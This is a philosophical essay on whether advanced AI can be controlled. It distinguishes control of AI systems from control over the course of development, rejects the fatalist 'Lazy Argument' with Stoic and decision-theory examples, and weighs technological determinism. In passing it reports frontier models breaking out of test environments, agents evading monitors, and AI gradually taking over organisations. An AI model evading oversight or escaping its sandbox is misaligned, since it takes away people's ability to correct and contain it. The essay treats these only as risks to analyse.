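# Does It Matter Whether Advanced AI Can Be Controlled? The Case for Acting under Partial Influence

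## What does it mean to say that advanced AI can or cannot be controlled?

Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can be controlled involves two questions. The first is whether people can direct, correct or shut down an AI system once it exists. The second is whether people can decide who develops such systems, when, in what order and under what conditions, and whether anyone develops them at all. Computer scientists have mostly worked on the first question, while historians and political scientists have asked who, if anyone, steers the development of technology.

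People who doubt either kind of control often go on to a practical conclusion, that there is no point in trying to shape what happens. In premises:

1. The outcome of advanced AI is not under our control.
2. It is worth acting only on what we control.
3. So it is not worth acting on the outcome of advanced AI.

The reasoning resembles the ancient Lazy Argument, which holds that action is pointless if fate has settled the outcome. Few people state it so baldly, but the economics writer Noah Smith comes close in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems make better AI systems ever faster. Smith wrote that if one is possible, it will happen, and "there's probably just not much we can do" about how it turns out. He drew a narrower conclusion than the one above, that the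 argument over slowing AI down is the wrong one to have.

### Models, agents and superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A company trains it on vast amounts of text and other data, and it can then write, program or answer questions on nearly any subject. Allan Dafoe, Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, gave Google's Gemini as an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

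An AI agent is a model that has been given tools and a goal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. It plans steps, runs code or browses the web, checks the result and continues, often with no person approving each step. This matters for control because an agent may have acted long before anybody reads the log, whereas an answer on a screen has no effect until somebody uses it.

"Advanced AI" ranges from present-day agents to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The most discussed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research that produces its successor, and the successor does that research better. A claim that is true of present-day agents may be false of superintelligence, and vice versa. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control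 to AI far below superintelligence.

The question is pressing in 2026 because people who build the strongest systems now raise it themselves. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026). *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026) also mentions reports of frontier models breaking out of their test environments and hacking real companies.

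### Control of what?

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four types of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at the gym because it has concluded that the passenger could use a workout. With each type, the car relies more on its own model of what is good for the passenger and the passenger decides less, until the AI is in charge under delegated control. "Under control" can therefore mean that a system obeys people or that it serves them well, and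 a system can do either without the other.

All four types are forms of *system control*, people's ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system once it exists. *Trajectory control* is people's ability to decide whether, when, in what order, by whom and under what conditions AI is developed, including whether self-driving cars are on the highway at all. People can have either kind of control without the other. A city council may ban a car that no passenger could stop, for example, and residents who never wanted self-driving cars may still get ones that obey their passengers perfectly.

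Researchers who write about "loss of control" usually mean system control, but some define its loss more strictly than others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares published definitions. One, from Bengio and colleagues, requires that AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Others require only that systems operate beyond human oversight. An agent that evades its monitors for an afternoon might meet the weaker definition but would not meet the stronger one, so two experts can agree on what has happened and still disagree about whether control has already failed.

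People can also lose control of AI without any misbehaviour on its part. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss, where a system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss, where people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also distinguishes a quick takeover from a gradual accumulation of small vulnerabilities that reaches a trigger point. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a gradual loss in which an office worker teaches an AI to do his job, the same happens at every level of the organisation, and the AI eventually runs it without having disobeyed anyone.

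### How much control, and whose?

Control comes in degrees. Yampolskiy counts a program that plays tic-tac-toe by fixed rules as fully controllable, because a programmer can verify its source code. The tide is at the other extreme, since nobody can control it. *Partial influence* lies between these extremes. It is the ability to change the probability, timing or severity of an outcome without being able to determine it. In Noahpinion, Smith estimates that if governments and companies halved the speed of AI progress, an intelligence explosion due in 2032 would come in 2037, and one due in 2028 would come in 2030. He calls this "small potatoes", and it may be, but such a delay would still be partial influence over timing.

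Much of the pessimism about system control concerns whether control can be complete. Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". He deliberately takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and requires it to be completely safe. On his argument, the most anyone can hope for is safer AI, which leaves room for a good deal of partial influence. He adds that partial safety is no safety when human existence is at stake, but that is a judgement about how much control would be enough, and it needs a separate argument.

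The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that he had been using "impossible" to mean that he could see no way to do something, when the word can also mean that someone has proved it impossible from stated axioms. Yampolskiy aims for proof. When Wang says that control is "hard to imagine", he means that he sees no way to achieve it, which is serious evidence from someone in his position but far from a proof.

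The question of control also includes who exercises it. One person can sometimes have influence by advising the people who decide. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he left the research centre he had founded to join DeepMind because he could better advise its leaders from inside, and that a great deal has depended on who was in the room at pivotal moments in history. A company can also hold back its own product. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reproduces Wang's statement that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months.

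A state can do more, at least for a time. According to Dafoe, the rulers of Tokugawa Japan gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without firearms for roughly 200 years. After American steamships arrived with cannon in 1853, Japan could no longer decide on its own whether to go without firearms.

So far, there has been more talk of all states acting together than examples of it. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and asked for practical solutions. The novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because a ban only ensures that "someone else" gets the technology first.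 Smith, who quotes him, is a little more hopeful and thinks a frightened world could manage a slowdown, though not a halt. Vinge's argument depends on there being someone else to get the technology first, so it applies more strongly to a state that acts alone than to states that act together and can check on each other.

With these distinctions in hand, consider the sentence "nobody can control AI":

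- About one person and the date on which superintelligence arrives, it is true. No individual can settle that.
- About a company and the release of its own next model, it is false, as Meta's delay of Muse illustrates.
- About a programmer and a tic-tac-toe program, it is plainly false.
- About developers and a guarantee that a frontier model will never violate its instructions, it looks true at present, given the test reports that TVW describes.
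- About all governments and the pace of AI progress, it is probably false, even on Smith's gloomy view.
- About all governments and a permanent halt, people disagree. Smith and Vinge think it true. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, presumably does not.

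One argument against trying to influence advanced AI is that we cannot control the outcome, and only what we control is worth acting on. This argument is valid only if "control" means the same thing in both premises. If it means full control, the first premise is true, but the second would also rule out wearing a seat belt, since wearing one does not guarantee that a passenger survives a crash. If it means any influence at all, the second premise is plausible, but the first becomes the much stronger claim that no person, company or government can influence the outcome. That claim needs evidence of its own, because it does not follow from the fact that no one is fully in charge.

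### Prediction and responsibility

Being able to predict something is different from being able to control it, though the two are often confused. Astronomers can work out the tides years ahead, but nobody can hold back the sea. Dafoe uses the tide in an analogy about history. Scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the water rises and falls with the Moon, even if the colleague cannot yet explain why. Similarly, history can follow large patterns even when a close look shows only people making choices. His main example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the density of transistors on a chip, which let people forecast computing power quite precisely years in advance. He sees the scaling laws that relate a model's size to its performance as a successor.

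Moore's law differs from the tide in one respect, however. People made it. Engineers and investors produced every point on that line, and if all of them had stopped, so would the line. A forecast that AI will reach some level by 2030 may therefore be a forecast of what people are going to choose, and its accuracy would not prove that they had no choice. (Dafoe would add that competition narrows the choice a good deal.)

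It is just as common to control something without being able to predict it. A programmer who writes a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, but she can switch it off whenever she likes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* says loss of control begins when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system, which combines two abilities that may fail at different times.

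People also mistake responsibility for control. An engineer who is one of a thousand on a project cannot decide whether the model is released, but she is still responsible for the safety test she skipped. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, suggested that some scholars of technology had insisted on human choice because they were frustrated with people who adopt harmful technologies and say competition leaves them no alternative. Dafoe agreed that critics often make this argument, recently about AI as well. He replied that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of where their effort will have lasting impact and where the system will resist with equal force. Both can be right, because the critics are asking who is responsible for a choice, while Dafoe is asking what a particular effort would achieve.

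### Four situations

System control and trajectory control can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. These combinations are pure cases, and the real world will fall somewhere between them.

| | People control the course of development | People do not control the course of development |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control the systems** | Steerable AI, by choice | Steerable AI, in a race that nobody directs |
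| **People cannot control the systems** | Unsteerable AI that people can still decline to build | Unsteerable AI that arrives regardless |

If both kinds of control exist, governments and companies decide what to build, and the systems follow instructions. The remaining danger comes from whoever gives the instructions. Yampolskiy warns of "explicitly malevolent orders", and TVW quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI.

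Developers can also have control over their own AI systems without anyone controlling the pace of AI development. Each developer might be able to shut down its own models, yet keep building new ones because its rivals do. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that shows how little a program's obedience guarantees. Someone could remove the safeguards from a program that had been proved safe and spread the altered copy beyond recall, even though the original remained as controllable as before.

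Another possibility is that no one could steer a superintelligence but people could still decide whether to build one. Wang's posts of November 2026 fit this combination best. He doubts that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, but he also wrote, as Lichtenberg reported, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable".

Without either kind of control, unsteerable systems arrive whatever people decide. Smith describes an intelligence explosion that is close to this case. In his account, AI crosses the threshold sooner or later, and alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, immediately falls behind. But he grants that people could delay the threshold by some years, so even in his scenario they have some influence.

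The two kinds of control also depend on each other. Weak trajectory control can weaken system control, because companies that feel unable to slow down while their rivals advance have a reason to hand decisions to AI faster than anyone can check them. Under recursive self-improvement, losing system control would also mean losing trajectory control. If people could not steer the AI systems that designed the next ones, they would lose their say over what came next.

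## If an outcome is beyond our control, is it pointless to act?

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, taught that everything happens by fate. Their critics objected that in that case nobody has a reason to do anything. This objection is the Lazy Argument, and Cicero, in *On Fate*, a dialogue from 44 BC, set it out using a sick man who wonders whether to call a doctor:

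1. If fate has decreed that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has decreed that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has decreed one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophy Etc's *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) generalises the argument beyond medicine to any future event and any act that might affect it. Cicero remarked that anyone who accepted the argument would have to give up acting altogether. He also noticed that it works just as well without fate, since it needs only the premise that "You will recover" has either always been true or always been false. This matters for AI because few people who think effort is futile believe in fate, but they can reach the same conclusion just by believing that things will turn out one way or the other.

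### "Whatever we do" and "because of what we do"

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some fated events are simple, while others are tied to the acts that bring them about. If fate has fixed the day of Socrates' death, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is going to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", just as it makes no sense to say that the wrestler Milo will wrestle at Olympia "whether or not he has an opponent". Modern scholars call such linked events *co-fated*. The sick man's recovery may be co-fated with his calling the doctor, in which case fate includes both, and he recovers because he called.

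O'Keefe (2016) retells the story with a snakebite in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*. Suppose prior causes have already settled that you will go to hospital, get the antivenom and live. It can still be true that you would die if you did not go. The same holds for thinking a decision over. If you are bound to accept a job after weighing it up, it does not follow that you would have accepted it without doing so.

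Determinism is the view that prior causes fix everything that happens, including human choices. Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone chooses. *Fate, Fatalism, and Agency in Stoicism* (1999) describes the step from determinism to fatalism as a common fallacy among students new to the subject. The paper also recalls an ancient story in which fatalism is true, though Cicero thought the story ridiculous. Daphitas, fated to die by falling from a horse, avoided all horses and then died falling off a rock known as "the horse". For fatalism to hold generally, something would have to defeat every precaution in this way, which determinism does not require. In a deterministic world, antivenom still saves the snakebite patient, who gets it only by going to hospital. Determinism therefore doesn't imply that an outcome will happen whatever people do, because their actions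 are among its causes.

The sceptic Carneades objected that if prior causes fix every event, then nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, he argued, so not everything happens by fate. Cicero thought this reasoning could hardly be tighter, and philosophers still disagree about whether determinism leaves anyone able to act otherwise than they do. Carneades was asking whether a sick man who sees a doctor could have stayed at home. The Lazy Argument is different, because it works only if seeing the doctor makes no difference to whether the man recovers. If nobody can act otherwise, that is as true of idle people as of busy ones, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer idleness.

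Hugh Rice, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, thinks Chrysippus's reply is exactly right, with two reservations. First, fatalism might still pose a problem for deliberation that the Lazy Argument does not capture. Second, a version of the argument that leaves out fate clearly fails, but Rice finds it much less clear which step is wrong.

*Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* (Charlow, 2020) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version of an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which someone in wartime Britain concludes during an air raid that precautions are pointless. The person reasons that if they are going to be killed, precautions will not help, and if they are not going to be killed, precautions are unnecessary. Stalnaker argues that each conclusion is reasonable on its own supposition, but neither is a valid deduction. Even if the person will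 be alive tomorrow, it does not follow that they would be alive if they stayed out of the shelter, because the shelter may be what saves them.

### The argument as a table

The air raid argument can also be applied to AI. If catastrophe comes, the effort to prevent it was wasted, and if it doesn't, the effort was unnecessary. As stated, this argument has the same flaw, since the effort may be the reason catastrophe doesn't come. But a defender can repair it by comparing only the costs.

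Suppose, purely for illustration, that effort costs 1 and catastrophe costs 100. The losses are then:

| | Catastrophe comes | Catastrophe does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort** | 101 | 1 |
| **Idleness** | 100 | 0 |

Idleness is better than effort by 1 in each column, and this time every comparison is true. A catastrophe after years of hard work is slightly worse than the same catastrophe after years of leisure. In decision theory, idleness *dominates* effort, which means that it gives a better result in every state of the world listed, and choosing a dominated option looks irrational.

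Paul Weirich begins the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* with a student who reasons like this about an exam. If he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he decides not to study. His mistake is to ignore the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. The usual remedy is to calculate each option's expected loss, which means multiplying the loss in each state by the probability of that state *if one takes that option*, and adding up the results. Suppose that effort cuts the probability of catastrophe from 0.4 to 0.3:

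- Effort: 0.3 × 101 + 0.7 × 1 = 31
- Idleness: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

The expected loss is 9 lower with effort, even though effort is worse by 1 in each column. If the probability were 0.4 whatever anyone did, the expected losses would be 41 with effort and 40 without, so effort would only add 1 to the loss. Dominance reasoning is therefore sound when the acts don't affect the probabilities, but can fail otherwise.

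The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey made this point about nuclear weapons, in a passage that the blog Commonplaces and Comments (2011) quotes. War is less terrible without nuclear weapons, and peace is better without them, so it seems a country should disarm whether war or peace is coming. But if the weapons deter an enemy, disarming makes war more likely. Jeffrey wrote that the argument needs an extra premise, that the probabilities of war and peace are the same "no matter which act is performed". A supporter of disarmament may answer that the weapons raise the risk of accidental war by as much as they lower the risk of deliberate war. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the causes of war, and comparing the outcomes can't establish it.

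Charlow gives a more everyday example from when he smoked. He preferred smoking to not smoking whether he assumed he would get cancer or assumed he would not, but it was still better to quit.

### A better table

Calculating expected losses gives the right answer, but it does not quite explain how an option can be worse in every column and still be the better choice. A different choice of columns makes this clearer. The philosopher David Lewis proposed dividing up the possibilities by how the outcome depends on the act, instead of by the outcome alone. If effort never backfires, there are three possibilities to consider, and the probabilities above give each of them a definite share:

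| | Catastrophe either way (0.3) | Catastrophe only if people are idle (0.1) | No catastrophe either way (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort** | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| **Idleness** | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The expected losses are still 31 for acting and 40 for idleness, but idleness no longer dominates. Its loss is 1 lower than that of acting in the outer columns and 99 higher in the middle one. The original table split that middle column in two. It counted effort that averts a catastrophe under "catastrophe does not come" and idleness that allows one under "catastrophe comes", so the two were never compared.

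In Chrysippus's terms, the outcome in the outer columns is simple, because it is the same whatever anyone does, while in the middle column it is co-fated with what people do. Anyone who thinks effort is pointless has to show that the middle column has a probability of zero, or so close to zero that the effort is not worthwhile. That might be true of some efforts, but showing this takes evidence about AI, companies and governments, and the fact that catastrophe will either come or not come is not such evidence.

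Effort must also cause the drop from 0.4 to 0.3. Weirich gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Similarly, suppose that cautious societies do more AI safety research and also build safer systems, but the research itself has no effect. More research would then be evidence of lower risk without reducing the risk. Some philosophers think a rational person should sometimes act in a way that is evidence of a good outcome even if the act doesn't help cause it, a view long debated through a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. The case for effort here doesn't depend on settling that debate, as long as effort does lower the risk.

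### Epictetus on what is up to us

Another argument for leaving the outcome of AI alone is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on effort being useless. It starts from Epictetus, a Stoic who taught in Greece in the early second century AD. His student Arrian composed the books that we have under his name, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*. *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* begins by dividing everything into what is up to us (opinion, pursuit, desire and aversion) and what is not (body, property, reputation and command). Living Stoicism (2024) reproduces a stricter passage from his *Discourses*, in which the only thing up to us is the right use of "appearances", meaning how we judge and respond to what strikes us.

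The future of AI is not up to any of us in this sense. Someone might conclude that a sensible person will look after her own judgement and character without trying to influence how superintelligence develops.

A person's health depends partly on what she eats and whether she sees a doctor. Epictetus put the body on the list of things that are not up to us, and he had a point, since a careful person can still fall ill. But a division into two has no separate place for outcomes that are partly up to us, so it puts them in the same class as the tide. If "attend only to what is up to us" were a rule about what to aim at, a sick man should not bother to call the doctor. That is the conclusion of the Lazy Argument, which the Stoics rejected.

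The Stoics thought it could make sense to act even when the outcome is beyond our control. O'Keefe explains that, in Epictetus's view, I do not control whether I am healthy, but I can aim at maintaining my health. Living Stoicism (2023) notes that health, family and security remain "preferred" for a Stoic even though they are external. Epictetus also lists pursuit among the things that are up to us. A sick man can choose to call the doctor, though he does not control whether it helps. Epictetus warned that people who treat external things as their own will lament and blame gods and men. That is advice about what to base one's happiness on, and one can follow it while working very hard for an external result.

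Modern versions of this advice sometimes confuse not worrying about an outcome with not thinking about it. *Some things are up to us and some are not*, in The Montreal Review, tells readers to focus only on what is up to them and not let externals worry them. A civil servant drafting an AI law could stop worrying about whether parliament will pass it, and she might sleep better. But she would still have to think about what the law would do if it passed, even though she only partly controls that, because otherwise she could not tell a good draft from one with a loophole.

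Epictetus's advice is a reasonable objection to paying attention to a problem without ever acting on it. Someone who spends every evening reading predictions of AI catastrophe, and does nothing different the next day, has lost some peace of mind without reducing any risk.

### "Ought implies can" when no one can do it alone

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. If I cannot swim, I have no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though I may have a duty to throw a rope or shout for help. The principle seems to excuse each government from doing anything about a danger that no government can stop.

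Take an invented case. Ten states are able to build a dangerous AI system. Any one of them can bring it into the world alone, so the only way to prevent it is for all ten to hold back. Each is able to hold back. An official in one of them might argue:

1. Our state ought to prevent this system only if it can.
2. It cannot, because any of the other nine could build the system anyway.
3. So it is not the case that our state ought to prevent it.
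4. So there is nothing that our state ought to do about it.

The argument is sound as far as the third line, at least if "can" means "can without help from the others". The fourth line does not follow. The state cannot prevent the system alone, but it can hold back, offer to hold back if the others do, admit inspectors, and put pressure on a state that refuses. The principle does not rule out a duty to do any of these. Similarly, if two people find a man trapped under a beam that neither can lift alone, neither has a duty to lift it single-handed, but it would be strange to conclude that both may walk away. Each ought at least to take one end or ask the other to.

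It is less clear who has the duty to *prevent* the system. All ten states together can do it, so perhaps all ten together ought to. But without a common institution they have no procedure for making decisions, as a company or a single state does, so one may doubt that they can have duties as a group. I think most officials would agree that it is more useful to read "they ought to prevent it" as shorthand for duties of the separate states, including a duty to set up an institution that could decide for all of them, because this gives each state something definite to do.

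What the tenth state should do then depends on what the other nine are likely to do. If they are certain to build the system, holding back will not prevent it, and the tenth state would need another reason to hold back. Proposing a treaty could still be worthwhile if there were a real chance that the others would sign.

Being unable to prevent an outcome is also different from being unwilling to. Suppose each of the ten governments says that it cannot prevent the system because the others will not hold back, while it has no intention of holding back itself. Then they fail to prevent the system only because all ten refuse. Each government can cite the other nine refusals as an excuse, but not its own. The same problem arises when a government excuses itself with Vernor Vinge's argument that "someone else" will get the technology first, because that government is the "someone else" for the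 other nine. A fair test is whether a government would hold back if it knew that the others were doing so. If it would not, its excuse fails. If it would, and simply has no way of checking on them, its claim is honest, and the remedy is to find a way of checking.

### Where the Lazy Argument holds

The Lazy Argument is still right in some cases. If nobody can change any feature of an outcome, trying to change it is pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* attributes this view to Chrysippus, with the example that every human being will die. It is therefore a waste of time to deliberate about whether to be mortal.

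Mortality also shows how narrow the exception is, because people may still be able to affect many features of an outcome they can't prevent. A person will certainly die, but she can often affect when she dies, how much pain she is in, and whether her children have enough to live on afterwards. Doctors, hospices and life insurance exist for this reason.

The Stoics used the image of a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog must go where the cart goes, but it can either walk behind or be dragged. Taken literally, the image describes a case where the outcome is settled but how the dog gets there is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry casts doubt on whether Chrysippus intended this, because he held that fate works through our acts rather than overriding them. The image is still a good description of what remains open when one thing is certain.

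Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, it could come in five years or in thirty, which would give the people working on how to control it more or less time. It could do more or less damage depending on whether it came with tested safeguards. Its benefits could go to a few companies or to most people, and the harm might or might not fall on those who had taken the risk. Anyone who concludes from its arrival that nothing can be done would also have to show that we cannot influence when it comes, how much damage it does, or who benefits and who is harmed.

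## Is the development of advanced AI inevitable?

Whether advanced AI is inevitable depends on how new technologies come about, which historians have debated for decades. Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society and follows its own course, which human choices hardly alter. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend an unusually strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion, though their argument may still be right.

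In their view, physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the future of civilisation "to a first approximation". Humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. As premises, the argument about AI is roughly this:

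1. New technologies appear soon after the things they depend on, and often several people invent them at once.
2. Societies that have never met develop much the same technologies when they face similar problems.
3. If a technology offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, and nothing else does the job nearly as well, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that can do entire jobs offers such an advantage.
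5. So somebody will build it.

They illustrate the advantage with cleaning. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

The conclusion is only that such AI will arrive. The claim about the same order and the same way is much stronger, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

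### Do inventions come when their time is ripe?

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues report that Bell's application was the fifth filing that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, while Kevin Kelly writes in *What Technology Wants* that Gray applied three hours before Bell. Whichever account is right, the world would have had telephones, so the disagreement doesn't affect the question of inevitability.

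Kelly has better evidence than anecdotes. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled lists of parallel discoveries, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The numbers fell off in the pattern of a Poisson distribution, which describes rare chance events in a large pool of candidates. If *m* is the number of people one would expect to make a given discovery independently, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is

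P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

Kelly takes the fit to mean that who discovers what is essentially random, which makes individual inventors look interchangeable. But the formula also gives a probability for *k* = 0, the discovery that nobody makes, and no list of inventions can include those. If the formula holds for them too, the probabilities are:

| Expected number of independent discoverers | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more |
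|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% |

Many inventions can therefore be made by several people at once even if many others are never made. If the expected number of discoverers for each possible discovery is 1, about a quarter of possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, enough to fill a long catalogue, but more than a third would have none, though somebody might still make them later. An invention is close to certain only if many people are trying separately and each has a fair chance of success.

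The sociologist Robert Merton argued that the lists greatly undercount multiples, because people drop their work when somebody else publishes first. The surveys that Kelly cites support him. Of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16 per cent three times or more. These results suggest a high expected number for the problems that scientists work on, but they aren't evidence about the problems that scientists ignore.

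Frontier AI is probably near the bottom of the table at present, since several well-funded companies are pursuing similar goals. But the number of separate attempts can change, because it depends on who can get chips, money and researchers, and governments and companies have some influence over all three.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites are in place. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The hourglass is a good counterexample. The maker of a "historical tech tree", a database of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, notes in the magazine Asterisk that glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europe had had mechanical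 clocks for a few decades. It seems that people could have made an hourglass for some 1,300 years before anyone did. GPT-4 presumably came so much faster because people were spending heavily to get it, so its timing depended on incentives as well as prerequisites.

A tech tree also determines only part of the order in which technologies are developed. Blown glass must come before the hourglass, but either the hourglass or the mechanical clock could come first. As Google DeepMind director Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, cars could have had seat belts from the start, since a seat belt doesn't require an engine. The same could be true of some AI safeguards. If a method for detecting deception in models doesn't need a more powerful model to work on, the method could be developed before or after that model.

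Kelly himself distinguishes an invention's general idea from its particular form. He cites the physicist Spencer Weart's work on the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States derived it independently, using different notation and assumptions. Four teams treated it only as theory. The other two used it in experiments, and one of those built the bomb. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable but its expression was not. Arguably, a good deal of twentieth-century history depended on which team put it to use.

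### Did isolated civilisations converge?

When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisations had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids around public plazas, dyed cotton clothing, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues take this as a sign that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They say that distant civilisations also independently developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel.

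The wheel is an awkward choice. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that a wheelbarrow needs no animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs. He also cites Roman concrete, which people lost the knack of making for nearly two thousand years, and the many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas that never developed a state. (Drago has a commercial interest as well. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on AI models aligned to individual users.)

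A determinist can reply that such societies don't count, because they weren't really technological civilisations. Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, examines five tests that people use, often without saying so, to decide which societies count:

- Does it have the familiar trappings, such as pyramids and roads? If those define a civilisation, then "all civilisations build them" is true by definition.
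- Did it leave lasting monuments? This favours societies that built in stone. The Kushans put up wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, and lightning burned them down.
- Did it serve its people well? Many inventive states treated their subjects badly, and nobody wants to leave their technology out of the record.
- Did it withstand shocks better than its neighbours? Some Bronze Age states fell to rivals who lacked their technology.
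- Did it help bring about the Industrial Revolution? Historians disagree about what caused that. If the cause was cheap coal, mining is what counts. If it was the spread of ideas, the printing press is.

Maas concludes that we should include all of these societies and judge each case individually, though he grants that recent societies can teach us more because they are more like ours. This seems right, and it undermines the claim that every society takes the same path. But it does less to show that AI is avoidable. A Mesoamerican city without carts had no rival with carts until the Spanish came, so it could go without them for centuries at little risk. Countries today trade with, spy on and prepare to fight one another, so a country that goes without a useful technology discovers the disadvantages much sooner.

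### How competition forces a technology through

Simultaneous invention explains how a technology becomes available. It doesn't explain why societies that dislike a technology end up using it. Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism*, a paper from 2015, proposed a mechanism, which he explained at more length to 80,000 Hours. He began from a well-known remark by an opponent of determinism, that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe's retort was that military and economic competition does the forcing. It works like this:

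1. A new technology makes some new way of living, producing or fighting possible.
2. At first each group can use it or ignore it, according to its own values.
3. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military strength.
4. That group's success puts pressure on its neighbours, who lose customers, territory or security.
5. The neighbours either adopt the technology or lose their resources to those who have.

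Most countries need not want the result, since a single one that adopts the technology can force it on the rest.

The larger the advantage a technology gives, the less time a reluctant country can hold out against it. Suppose two economies start out equal, and a new technology lets one grow by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2. After 20 years the first is only about a fifth larger, a gap the second can probably tolerate. If the technology instead raises growth to 10 per cent, the first economy is about four and a half times as large after 20 years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Barnett and colleagues insist on a "quick" and "overwhelming" advantage, and why they think AI offers one.

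Competition can also work without any wars or bankruptcies. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel instead of building aeroplanes and crashing them until one flies. Similarly, governments imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and act before that happens. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. It makes competition more powerful, but it can also lead a government to respond to a rival's lead that doesn't exist.

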